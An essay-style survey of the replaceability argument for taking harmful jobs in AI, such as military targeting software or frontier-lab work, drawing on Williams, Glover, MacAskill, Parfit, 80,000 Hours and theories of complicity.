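# "Someone else will do it": the replaceability argument for taking or keeping a job in harmful AI work

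## What the argument says and where it came from

The replaceability argument is the claim that taking a job in harmful work is acceptable, or at least less bad than it looks, because someone else would do the work anyway. People have made it about jobs in banking, oil and the arms industry. In artificial intelligence (AI), it comes up mostly about military contracts and about jobs at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general models.

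In one hypothetical case, a software engineer is offered a job working on a system that helps an army choose targets. She thinks the system will get civilians killed. She also thinks the company has plenty of other applicants, and that the army will get the system at about the same time whether or not she works on it. In another, a frontier AI company offers a job to a researcher who does safety work, meaning work to reduce the risk that AI models cause serious harm. He believes the company is building dangerous models too quickly and that hiring people like him helps it continue. But if he declines, the company will offer the job to the next candidate, who may worry less about the danger than he does.

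The engineer's situation is current. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, on the use of AI on classified networks. By October the departure of two Google DeepMind researchers had drawn attention to how Google oversees such work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). People disagree about whether this kind of work is harmful, but the replaceability argument concerns only workers who already believe it is.

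### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If I turn the post down, someone else will fill it.
2. That person, the replacement, will do at least as much harm in it as I would.
3. All that counts morally about my choice is the difference it makes to what happens.
4. So it is acceptable for me to take the post.

Writers on careers call the "difference" in the third line counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. The usual illustration is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations and seems to have saved 100 lives. If she had chosen another profession, the hospital would probably have hired someone else, who would have saved many of the same patients, so her counterfactual impact is smaller than 100 lives. The example appears in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t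 as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, a 2015 post by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) gives a similar example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. Her replacement would have saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week.

The same subtraction works for harm. Suppose the engineer would do harm *h* in the job, a replacement would do harm *r*, and the company has probability *p* of finding a replacement. By accepting, she adds *h* − *p* × *r* to the total harm. If a replacement is certain and would do equal harm, she adds none, which is the result she hopes for. If the job has an even chance of staying empty and any replacement would do equal harm, she adds half of *h*. Todd objects that people who use the argument assume the answer is zero.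 Replaceability shows that a worker's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and the remaining harm can still be large.

The formula is also too simple, because it stops at the first replacement. If the engineer accepts, the person who would have had her post works somewhere else, perhaps displacing a third person, and so on in a displacement chain. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, had already criticised comparing one worker with one replacement for this reason. The engineer's own alternatives matter too. If another job would let her do as much good and no harm, she should take it, however many people want the post on the targeting system.

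Critics dispute different premises of the argument. One premise is that someone else will fill the post, which depends on how the employer hires and can be false. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, points out that some firms hire every good enough applicant instead of filling a quota, so a refusal leaves them with one fewer employee. At other firms, an extra applicant still changes total employment by some fraction of a job. The fraction depends on elasticities, meaning how strongly hiring and job-seeking respond to wages.

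Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, challenges the same premise by pointing to the worker's skills. In his Cambridge course he presents "If you don't do it, someone else will" as a line that employers use on reluctant staff, and he tells students to replace "will" with "might". Few people have a mathematician's training, and a new team may be unable to continue the old team's work if nobody stays to explain it. Delay alone can be enough, since a software vulnerability or a military target may be useful only briefly. Chiodo's logical argument is less convincing. He notes that the employer's sentence is equivalent to "If no-one else does it, you will", which he calls absurd, but as bare logic both sentences mean only that somebody will do the work. The comparison does reveal that the employer has assumed, but not shown, that the work will get done whatever anyone decides.

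The premise about the replacement's conduct raises the matter of skill in another way. Todd observes that an employer's top candidate is often much better than the next one. For a surgeon that is a reason to take the job. For someone who thinks the work harmful it may be a reason to refuse, since a weaker replacement would build the system later or not as well. (The engineer could answer that a badly built targeting system kills more bystanders, so the effect of skill depends on the harm in question.)

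One can also accept the argument's claims about hiring but reject its conclusion, by denying that the difference a person makes is all that matters morally. Todd gives the example of a hitman about to shoot someone. Most moral theories that look beyond consequences hold that it would still be wrong for you to shoot the victim first. Philosophers who reply this way usually appeal to complicity or integrity, and both objections apply however many other applicants there are. Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to, or joining in, a wrong that others carry out. Integrity, in Bernard Williams's sense, means acting in line with the commitments that make up one's own life.

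### Three versions

The simplest version of the argument is "my refusal changes nothing". If the worker who says this is right, taking the job is no worse than refusing it. She has offered an excuse for taking it, but no reason to prefer it.

"Better me than someone worse" does give a reason. MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, applied it to bankers on BBC radio. According to 80,000 Hours' *Today Show* (2011), he argued that a person who takes a banking job to give the money away probably keeps out someone who would have done no good with the money, and may do the job with less of the short-term thinking that led to the 2008 crisis. In his paper, MacAskill imagines an engineer at a petrochemical company who cares about the climate and so emits no more carbon dioxide than her replacement would, and possibly less. He also cites Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his munitions factories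 for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have. Another case is Williams's chemist, whose place in a weapons factory would go to a more zealous man. Outside such examples, the worker seldom knows who the replacement would be, and someone who wants the salary has a motive to think badly of that person.

The third version, "I can change things from inside", relies on influence from inside, which is the effect an employee has on an employer's conduct by staying and arguing, voting, refusing tasks or reporting. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*, an early post on banking, includes all three versions and suggests that an industry may never become ethical unless people who care about ethics join it. This third version is hard to reconcile with "my refusal changes nothing". An engineer who thinks the targeting system will come out the same whoever writes it has little reason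 to expect her presence to change it. She can believe both only if the job is easy to fill and also gives whoever holds it some real discretion.

The safety researcher is more likely to talk about influence. But if the company can easily replace him, his replacement would do most of the safety work too, so he adds less good as well as less harm. To justify the job, he needs a reason to think the good he does is harder to replace than the harm. MacAskill's bankers had one, since hardly any other banker would have given the money away. A safety researcher might point to an unusual skill, or to a willingness to object that the next candidate lacks.

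### Companies that argue the same way, and workers who do not need to

Companies reason this way about their rivals when they argue that if they decline to supply something, a competitor will. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. "If it's going to happen anyway", he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email, which Altman sent some months before he, Musk and others founded OpenAI. In it, he combines the claim that refusal changes nothing with the claim that his side would be better than the alternative.

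In the company's version of the argument, the replacement is another firm, and facts about job applicants do not show whether that firm exists. The relevant questions are whether a rival could supply the same thing, how soon, and on what terms. A company might fill the engineer's post within a week and yet be the only one able to carry out the contract, or it might find her very hard to replace even though its customer has seven other suppliers. Workers sometimes borrow the company's version and say that even if the whole team refused, the customer would go elsewhere. That may be true, but having many applicants for their jobs is not evidence for it.

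Many people who take military work don't need either version of the argument, because they see nothing wrong with the work. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Among those who were finishing their degrees or had just graduated, 48% had no concern about their work being used for military purposes, and some respondents described such work as patriotic or an honour. Another 30% said it was a concern or a strong concern. Students who had voiced some ethical concern, but had still applied to a company whose record conflicted with it, commonly gave the replaceability argument, saying that the company would just hire someone else.

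The sample is small and, as the researchers say, not representative. While 30% of respondents were concerned about military use, they guessed that only 17% of their field felt the same. A worker who underestimates how many colleagues share her concerns will overestimate how easily the company can replace her. The guess may be more accurate than it looks, though, because people who volunteer for such surveys tend to be more socially engaged than their peers.

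Opinion also varies widely by task. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% on surveillance tools, and 6% on military logistics. An engineer who writes logistics software is much less likely to feel she needs an excuse than one who works on weapons.

### How 80,000 Hours promoted the argument and then apologised

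80,000 Hours began as a community of about 40 people, many of them in Oxford, who wanted to do as much good as possible with their careers. In November 2011 MacAskill, then writing as Will Crouch, set out their case in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Banking as an ethical career* (2011). He argued that a banker who gave away half of a large income would do more good than a charity worker, partly because someone else would otherwise do the charity worker's job, whereas nobody else would make the banker's donations. He was using replaceability to discount the good done in charities and had not yet applied it to harm done in banks.

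The first reader to comment pointed out that a professional hit man who donated half his fees could say all the same things, including that someone else would take his place. MacAskill answered with the doctrine of double effect, under which it can be permissible to cause harm as an unintended side effect of pursuing a much greater good, but not as a means to it. He said any harm a banker does is a side effect, while a hit man kills to earn his money. This is a respectable reply, but in making it MacAskill gave up the premise that only the difference a person makes counts. A hit man may be just as certain to be replaced as a banker, and MacAskill distinguished them by what each intends.

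The early banking post then made the argument about harm directly. Its author asked whether, if banking is bad, it is also bad to become a banker, and answered that one recruit does much less harm than one might think because so many people want the top jobs. The author accepted that some harm remained, so nobody should take such a job without planning to do something good with it, and left for later posts the question of whether there are things one should not be party to at all. MacAskill's 2013 paper went further, arguing that it is often ethically better to earn and donate in a "morally controversial" career than in a harmless one that pays less. His examples of controversial careers included work for petrochemical companies and the arms industry. He excluded what he called reprehensible careers, such as hit man or concentration camp guard.

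In the 2015 post, Todd withdrew part of this. He wrote that people were using replaceability to ignore the harm they would do in a job, as well as the good they would do at an effective charity, and that both were mistakes in most circumstances. He admitted that 80,000 Hours had on occasion presented "a misleadingly simple view" in its early days, on which a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. He apologised on behalf of himself and his colleagues, but still thought the basic argument was a good one. He said that some people may have been put off working for high-impact organisations, but did not mention anyone who had taken a harmful job because of the argument.

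It is not entirely clear how far 80,000 Hours had taken the argument. In a comment under Kuhn's essay, Todd denies that the charity ever said replaceability reduces the net direct impact of a harmful career to zero, and he cites MacAskill's work in support. The banking post supports Todd's account. MacAskill's petrochemical example supports it less well, because MacAskill concludes there that the engineer makes nobody worse off by taking the job.

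The charity's later advice is much more cautious. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which dates from 2017 and has been updated since, calls it a mistake "in the vast majority of cases" to take a job whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even when the benefits seem larger. Several of its reasons, including damage to the worker's reputation and character, apply even if the worker is sure that the employer would find a replacement. The charity lists weapons development among the jobs that are probably ruled out, but warns that the list does not come from thorough research. It refers readers to a separate review for jobs at leading AI labs.

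## Thought experiments about refusing work that someone else will do

An engineer considering a job at a real company can only guess who would take her place and how much harm that person would do, but a philosopher can stipulate both in a thought experiment. Suppose the engineer knows that the next candidate will accept the job and build the same targeting system. The only premise left to test is the moral one, that the difference she makes is all that counts. If taking the job still seems wrong, something else must count as well. Thought experiments can't show how often real workers are in this position.

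The best-known cases are Bernard Williams's, from *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J.J.C. Smart. Smart defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever one produces the most well-being overall, and Williams attacks it. Williams used imagined cases but admitted that they can beg questions, because they remove alternatives that a real person would have and leave out how the person got into the situation. His later essay *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* concentrates on what he called a reliable choice, in which it is certain beyond reasonable doubt that refusing will lead to the worse outcome. He thought it a "cop-out" for opponents of utilitarianism to escape every such case by doubting that the detestable act would work.

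### George and Jim

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he is opposed to such research, though his wife sees nothing particularly wrong with it. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does, and that if he refuses, the job will certainly go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder. He is asking George partly because this other man alarms him.

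Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, walks into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, picked at random, as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, but if he declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the prisoners and the other villagers are begging him to accept.

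In both cases, if the agent refuses, someone else will do what he refused to do, and the result will be worse. A utilitarian therefore thinks it obvious that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. Williams says the utilitarian solution would be wrong in George's case. He supposes that the utilitarian is "probably right" about Jim, but denies that this is obvious.

Williams doesn't fully explain the difference. He asks how far an objection to killing people is an objection to their deaths. If Jim hates killing mainly because he cares whether people live, the same concern gives him a reason to save the nineteen. Williams also asks how much it matters that Jim's prisoners are actual people in front of him, while the victims of George's research are hypothetical or in the future. A utilitarian can fairly object that people killed by a chemical weapon in ten years' time will die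 just as Jim's prisoners would, and it is hard to say why George should care less about them because he can't see them. The cases also differ in scale. Jim could save nineteen lives, while George could only slow a research programme somewhat, so a reader who judges the cases differently may be responding to that difference.

### Why Williams objects to the reasoning

Williams objects to how utilitarians reach an answer, even when the answer is right. He argues that they have to accept what he calls negative responsibility. On this view, if I know that refusing will lead to a worse outcome than accepting, I am as responsible for that outcome as for anything I do myself, even if someone else's decision brings it about. Williams agrees that the dead villagers' relatives could truthfully tell Jim that he might have prevented the killings. But Jim would not have made Pedro shoot. Pedro and the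 captain have their own aims, and if the captain said Jim had left him no alternative, he would be lying. The same goes for an employer who tells the engineer that her refusal will only bring in someone worse, because the employer decides whom to hire and what to build.

Williams then turns to commitments, the projects and convictions around which people build their lives. A utilitarian counts George's opposition to chemical weapons as one satisfaction among many, and tells him to set it aside if the total comes out against it. On this view, George could refuse the job if his rival were lazy, but has to help make the weapons he opposes because the rival is zealous. Williams thinks it absurd to ask a person to let other people's plans decide whether he acts on his deepest convictions. He calls it an attack on the person's integrity, in the literal sense of wholeness, because it cuts him off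 from the source of his actions.

Venkatesh (2024), in *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, points out that Williams denied that George and Jim were counter-examples meant to prove utilitarianism false by showing that it gives bad advice, though later readers often took them that way. On Venkatesh's reading, the objection is about psychology. Someone who fully accepts utilitarianism has to see her own projects as no more important than anyone else's and be ready to drop any of them when that would do more good overall. Nobody can see a project that way and still be committed to it in Williams's sense. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, whom Venkatesh discusses, replies that any plausible morality will require people to put their commitments aside in an emergency. That seems right about Jim, and Williams would agree, but it is less clear that the slightly faster weapons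 programme in George's case is an emergency.

Williams does not claim that these considerations solve the dilemmas. An engineer could accept everything he says about integrity and still take the job. But he rules out treating her conviction that the work is wrong as just one more preference to add to the total when she decides.

### Glover and "not through me"

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) starts with a scientist much like George. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no research on chemical weapons, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover notes that the same argument could defend almost any wicked job, including running a gas chamber at Belsen. Most people won't take the argument seriously in such cases, but Glover thinks anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find it very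 hard to refute.

Glover first deals with a similar excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, though the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover answers with a principle of divisibility, that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor has to count his fraction of it. An engineer who writes a hundredth of a targeting system therefore can't treat her share of the harm as zero. But this doesn't answer the scientist's argument, because his replacement would contribute the same share.

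Glover argues that it doesn't help to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, either. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he says that a fair description of the act must include the facts that affect its consequences. The question then becomes what would happen if every biologist took such a job whenever an equally good biologist would otherwise take it, and the answer is the one the scientist began with.

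Glover finds a more promising answer in the side effects of refusing. A scientist who declines can look for socially useful research, whereas the other applicants probably don't choose their work for its usefulness. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues who respect him, while a disappointed applicant would only have complained about the shortage of jobs. He can also campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. These effects often favour refusal, but Glover can imagine a scientist very like George, with no influence, a large family and hardly any prospect of other work. Glover concludes that where the side effects aren't enough, one should accept that refusing makes no difference and stop looking for an absolute prohibition, so he would probably tell George to take the job. He adds, not entirely as a joke, that it may sometimes be better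 not to publicise this conclusion.

Glover calls the opposing view the Solzhenitsyn principle. In his Nobel lecture, the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that a brave person takes no part in lies, even if they come into the world and rule it without his help. Glover's main objection is that other people suffer so that one person can keep his hands clean. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire, whose one good deed was to give a beggar an onion. Her guardian angel is pulling her out with the onion when other sinners catch hold of her. She kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

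Glover suspects that people slide from admiring those who refuse to thinking that they chose rightly. In Glover's view, if Jim said he could not bring himself to shoot, he would be showing a fine trait that had too strong a hold on him. If he said he had read an article by Bernard Williams and must keep his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives, he would be like the woman with the onion. Glover also objects, less convincingly, that the Solzhenitsyn principle relies on a doubtful moral difference between acting and failing to act. Williams had already written that this distinction tends to break down in very hard cases, and he relied instead on the difference between one's own projects and other people's.

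Williams replied in the later essay that the words "not through me" do not express a motive. Whoever says them has some other reason for refusing, which may be fear, pride, or hatred of what the weapons do. Integrity isn't a motive either. A person shows it by acting on what she cares about most deeply, and when she does, she is thinking about those things rather than herself. The charge of self-indulgence fits someone whose real concern is his image of himself as a man of principle, but it can also fit a utilitarian who is pleased with his own benevolence.

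So Williams and Glover agree about the Jim who cites the article, but they still disagree about George. Williams has shown that George could refuse from a decent motive. That doesn't make the refusal right when the rival will do more damage and George's own children will suffer some of the harm.

### MacAskill's defence of harmful careers

MacAskill asks the narrower question of which career is best for someone who wants to help others and plans to give away much of what she earns. His defence of controversial careers therefore rests partly on donations, so not all of it applies to a worker who intends to keep her salary.

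MacAskill has to answer the objection that one may not harm some people in order to help others. A surgeon, for example, must not kill a patient and share out her organs, even to save five lives. MacAskill replies that the patient would have lived if the surgeon had left her alone, whereas the petrochemical engineer's victims will suffer from climate change whoever holds her post. Carbon dioxide harms everyone a little. If the engineer causes no more of it than her replacement would, nobody is worse off, and the people who receive her donations are better off. MacAskill compares her to Jim and suggests asking the worst-off people in the world what they would like her to do. He says that if they understood the facts, they would all ask her to take the job, since they have some chance of gaining and no risk of losing.

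Taking the job could still increase the harm, though, since the company might have left the post empty, or the engineer might be better at the job than the runner-up. MacAskill allows for a weaker runner-up when he discusses charity workers, but he says there is no reason to expect the engineer to produce more carbon dioxide than her replacement. A better engineer may reduce emissions by wasting less fuel, or increase them by helping the company sell more of it.

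The comparison with Jim is also selective, because Williams reached the opposite verdict in his case about a job. Jim's prisoners are also begging him to shoot, whereas nobody has asked the engineer for anything. MacAskill has only inferred what well-informed people would say.

Taking a harmful job often unavoidably changes who is harmed. MacAskill's example is a trader whose speculation on wheat makes food prices less stable. She would make different trades from her replacement, so she would harm some people who would otherwise have been safe. The same is probably true of targeting software, since two engineers will make different mistakes that kill different civilians. For the trader, MacAskill returns to his 2011 answer about bankers, that the harm is an unintended side effect because she would earn the money harmlessly if she could.

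If she does less harm than her replacement, he compares her to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people onto one, and she has a reason to take the job even if she gives nothing away. If she does as much harm or more, he compares her to a pilot who bombs a munitions factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die. The good then has to be much greater than the harm, so saving 101 civilians would not justify killing 100 others.

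This is plausible for the trader. It fits weapons work less well, although MacAskill includes the arms industry among the controversial careers. The engineer can at least say that neither she nor the army wants the civilian deaths. George can't say that about the victims of chemical weapons, because the weapons are meant to kill people. He would draw his salary even if nobody ever used them, so the deaths are not strictly his means of earning a living, but nobody would pay him to work on a weapon that couldn't kill.

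MacAskill next uses the case of Oskar Schindler to test the objection to working for a harmful organisation. Schindler ran factories that made mess kits, and later ammunition, for Nazi soldiers, and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Anyone who makes the objection has to explain why he acted well in running the factories. MacAskill thinks Schindler was right to stay even if he could have escaped and saved far fewer people.

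An opponent can pass this test fairly easily. Schindler controlled the factories and ran them inefficiently on purpose. He was working against the harm and rescuing people the regime meant to kill. An employee who works on the targeting system as her manager asks is doing neither. If she tries to copy Schindler by working slowly, she faces a problem Glover saw for his chemical-weapons scientist, who plans to do just enough to avoid dismissal. The plan requires constant deception, and Glover doubts that a person can keep such a habit out of the rest of his life. Schindler's story refutes the claim that working for an evil organisation is always wrong, but it doesn't help someone who says her refusal would change nothing, because people admire Schindler for making a large difference.

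MacAskill grants that integrity gives George a strong reason to refuse, but he describes two conditions under which other workers have no such reason. One is that the worker has no deep commitment against the job, which is true of many young people who have not yet settled what they stand for. This is sound, and it covers a lot of people. Someone who thinks a project harmful but hasn't built her life around opposing it can't appeal to integrity in Williams's sense, though she still has whatever reason the harm itself gives her.

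The other condition is that the commitment rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for a petrochemical company because people who do so usually damage the climate. MacAskill says that if she could do more for the climate by taking the job and giving away her pay, integrity requires her to revise her attitude. He offers as a model Friedrich Engels, a communist who worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing.

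This second condition threatens what MacAskill has just granted about George. If George's deepest wish is for the world to contain fewer chemical weapons, then by MacAskill's reasoning he is mistaken to refuse the job, because his rival would produce more of them. If George does have a reason of integrity to refuse, he must instead be committed to not making such weapons himself, and MacAskill hasn't shown that this is a mistake. The example of Engels doesn't show it either. Wanting to end capitalism is different from vowing to stay out of business, and Williams could say that Engels acted on what he cared about most. Engels would be a closer parallel to George if he had taken a job breaking strikes.

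### Reprehensible jobs and the hitman

MacAskill gives several reasons for excluding what he calls reprehensible careers, such as those of hit men and camp guards. A morally sensitive person probably couldn't bring herself to do such work, and a philanthropist who did would put other people off philanthropy. He also thinks that objections which don't depend on consequences are much stronger against these careers. A critic on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog rejects the practical reasons, replying that people who think of themselves as good have committed horrendous crimes, and that drug traffickers who pay for schools and clinics often win public admiration. The critic argues that unless someone can draw an independent line between controversial and reprehensible careers, replaceability will justify any job that an equally qualified person is willing to do.

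In the comments, Richard Yetter Chappell distinguished reprehensible jobs, which involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of rights, from banking, where the harm is indirect and may be the fault of the system more than of any one person. The critic replied that a hit man's job would still be reprehensible if ten hit men each gave their victim a dose of poison too weak to kill by itself. The reply matters for weapons software, which large teams build in pieces that are harmless on their own.

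In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Cholbi instead considers jobs wrong in themselves if they involve killing or severely injuring people, cheating them, violating their rights or causing them significant harm. One of his examples is developing ever more lethal microbes for warfare. This would rule out George's job no matter how many other people were waiting to take it. But Cholbi admits that a precise criterion is hard to find, and "significant harm" might also cover the petrochemical engineer's job, unless one already accepts MacAskill's claim that she causes none.

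Cholbi himself relies on replaceability when he discusses good jobs. His biochemist, Gina, may turn down a job lobbying for a drug that could prolong the lives of hundreds of newborn children a year, partly because the company can easily find another lobbyist. She owes the world a fair share of good work, and her share does not grow when other people neglect theirs. Cholbi doesn't apply this reasoning to harmful work, but one could. If other people's neglect can't add to Gina's duties, it is hard to see why other people's willingness to make weapons should release George from a duty not to help make them.

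In the hitman case from the 2015 80,000 Hours post, you shoot the victim just before the hitman would. This is a simpler test of the moral premise. The victim dies at almost the same moment either way, so you have made hardly any difference. If it was still wrong to shoot, the premise that only the difference you make counts is false. A strict utilitarian can keep the premise by saying that the act is bad only for its side effects, such as the damage to your character, but that seems a poor explanation of why shooting somebody is wrong.

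The hitman case therefore shows that "my refusal changes nothing" is not a complete justification. It doesn't rule out "better me than someone worse", because nobody benefits when you shoot before the hitman does. When Jim shoots, one prisoner dies who would have died anyway, and nineteen others live. A worker who could show a gain on that scale would have a serious argument that the hitman case doesn't refute. She is also less directly involved in causing harm than Jim or the hitman, and how much that excuses her depends on a theory of complicity.

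### Uncertainty, repetition and other workers

George has only the older chemist's word that the rival will certainly get the post, and the older chemist is trying to recruit him. A small doubt about this can reverse whether accepting the job reduces harm. Suppose George would do 10 units of harm in the job and the rival would do 12. If the rival is certain to replace him, George prevents 2 units by accepting. If the chance is only 80%, and the post otherwise stays empty, the expected harm from refusing is 9.6 units, so accepting adds 0.4. The break-even chance is 10 in 12, or about 83%. The closer the two men are in zeal, the surer George has to be that the rival would replace him. Williams allows that the more horrible an act is, the more probable its good result has to be to justify it.

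Doubt affects Jim's choice differently, because if he shoots one prisoner and the captain then breaks his word, twenty people die, as they would have if he had refused. Williams says of a similar case that accepting can't lead to more deaths than refusing, so any chance that the others will keep their promise favours accepting. A worker who accepts a job can make things worse, because the employer might otherwise have failed to fill it. How often that happens depends on the labour market, but the possibility alone makes Jim a poor model for someone choosing a job.

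Jim also acts only once, whereas George would go to the laboratory every working day, and Venkatesh expects the job to change him. He would hear more arguments for chemical weapons, probably lose the freedom to campaign against them, and gain an interest in their success. His opposition might otherwise have guided his votes, protests and conversations for decades. A utilitarian has to count that loss, so George may have a good utilitarian reason to refuse. Williams thought that no such remoter effect would change the utilitarian's answer, but when he considered the effects on George, he mainly discussed George's bad feelings.

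MacAskill recognises that colleagues may corrupt an idealistic worker, so he suggests that she publicly announce her plans to donate, or even bind herself to them with a legal deed. These precautions protect her donations, but they would not stop her from gradually coming to think the work harmless. He also suggests trying a lucrative career for a year or two to see how great the risks are, but by then the job may already have changed how she judges them.

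Finally, the rival's character is fixed, and George is the only person in the story with a decision to make. Williams thought George too obscure for his choice to set a precedent. Glover gave more weight to influence, because small effects can build on one another in what he called spirals. Each extra vote for a minor party, for example, makes the next voter a little more willing to support it. Refusals might spread in the same way, although Glover admits that nobody can say where a spiral starts or how fast it will grow. The next candidate may also have scruples. If he too has been told that a zealot will take the job if he refuses, he and George might each accept because they expect the other to, although both would prefer the post to stay empty.

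## Complicity in harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose the engineer takes the job and the targeting system kills civilians. She can say that just as many would have died if she had refused. Her excuse raises a puzzle about overdetermination, which occurs when an outcome has two or more causes, each enough to produce it alone. For example, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that excuses one of them, it excuses the other too, which would mean that neither did wrong in deliberately shooting him.

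### Parfit's two explanations

The philosopher Derek Parfit discusses the gunmen in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), although he agrees with much of what the engineer would say. In another of his cases, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You could be one of the four, but if you leave, a fifth person will take your place, and you could save ten other people elsewhere on your own. Parfit says you should save the ten. His reasoning, which applies replaceability to good work, is hard to fault.

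Parfit therefore holds that an act harms someone only if that person would otherwise have been better off. He accepts that neither gunman harms the victim on this view, but says they still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm someone. The set includes only the acts of the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Without the word "smallest", the group could include Fred Astaire, since the victim would also have lived if he and both gunmen had acted differently.

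This works for the gunmen, but of the engineer and her would-be replacement, only she has acted. He works somewhere else and has written no targeting software; he only would have accepted the job. She can't be wrong for acting together with someone who did nothing. Grouping her with her actual colleagues doesn't help if the company could have replaced them all. Parfit's test may even clear her. If the general who ordered the system could have prevented the deaths by not ordering it, he alone is the smallest group that could have prevented them, and the engineer isn't part of it.

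Parfit welcomes a result like this in one case. X has tricked you into drinking a poison that will kill you painfully within minutes. Y can save another person's life, but only by doing something that kills you immediately and painlessly. Parfit says that Y should do it and that X is the real murderer. The engineer might compare the general to X and herself to Y. But Y saves somebody, while an engineer whose refusal would change nothing saves nobody. The poison will also kill you without Y's help, whereas the general can't have his system until somebody agrees to build it.

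Parfit later gave up the appeal to sets of acts, calling it his own mistake in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988). There he says that neither gunman acts wrongly in the objective sense, which takes account of all the facts, although the two together do. Blame depends on what each had reason to believe and what he intended. If neither gunman knew about the other, each attempted murder. If they agreed in advance to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would. If they made no agreement but each was certain that the other would fire, Parfit asks about their motives. Members of a firing squad may be obeying orders or trying to spare one another the responsibility of having killed, and he says only that such motives may deserve blame, depending on the details. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's original explanation and argues that wrongness in these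 cases depends on the agents' intentions.

On the later view, it matters when the engineer thought of her replacement. If she was sure before she signed that the next candidate would do the same work, she resembles the gunman who knows the other will fire, and one has to ask why she wanted the job. If she thought of it only after a friend criticised her, she resembles the gunman who believed he was alone. She took the job expecting her work to cause deaths, and it was only luck that another applicant would have done the same work.

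### Whether an accomplice has to make a difference

A theory of complicity starts with a wrongdoer, whom lawyers call the principal, and explains how other people are involved, rather than starting with the group that produced the harm. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner argues that an accomplice must contribute causally to the principal's wrong, but that she can do so even if the wrong would have happened without her. He compares such accomplices to an arms dealer who says that someone else would have made the sale.

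Gardner grants that competitors might have delivered the same weapons on the same day at the same price. But he denies that the deals the dealer prevented cancel out the deals he made. The dealer has to justify his own deals, not his competitors', and he can cite the ones he prevented as a justification only if he went into business to prevent them rather than for the money.

Christopher Kutz denies that an accomplice has to contribute causally to a harm. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains that he rejects two common assumptions, that I am accountable for a harm only if I made a difference to it, and only if I could control whether it happened. A large group can do great harm even though no member meets either condition. In Kutz's theory, members are accountable because they each intend to do their part in what the group is doing. One of the opening cases in *Complicity* (Kutz 2000)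 is helping to design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerous fuel system. The designer is in much the same position as the engineer.

Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replies to Gardner that adding and subtracting wrongs can't show that someone was a cause. If I give a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of his green one, I subtract a murder in green and add a murder in red, but I contribute nothing to the killing. Kutz then discusses people who help without having any effect. A New Zealander called Larkin overheard some men planning to rob a liquor store and went, uninvited, to keep watch outside. The court decided that he had arrived too late to be an accomplice. Kutz says that if Larkin had come in time, he would have been complicit even if the burglars had never needed a warning, because his help could have made a difference.

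The law gives both Gardner and Kutz some support. According to Dyson's *The Contribution of Complicity* (2022), English law requires that an accomplice's help contribute significantly to the crime, but not that the crime would have failed without it. That is close to Gardner's view. The Model Penal Code, a model for American state laws, also covers people who try to help and fail, as Kutz would like.

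Their dispute matters less to the engineer than one might expect, because the army uses her code to choose targets. Kutz himself gives the example of a footballer, Zidane, who caused a goal because France would not have scored two seconds later if he had not headed the ball, even if a teammate might have scored soon afterwards. In the same way, the engineer's software can cause a strike that a replacement's software would otherwise have caused. People find "someone else would have done it" more persuasive when they confuse it with "I didn't do it".

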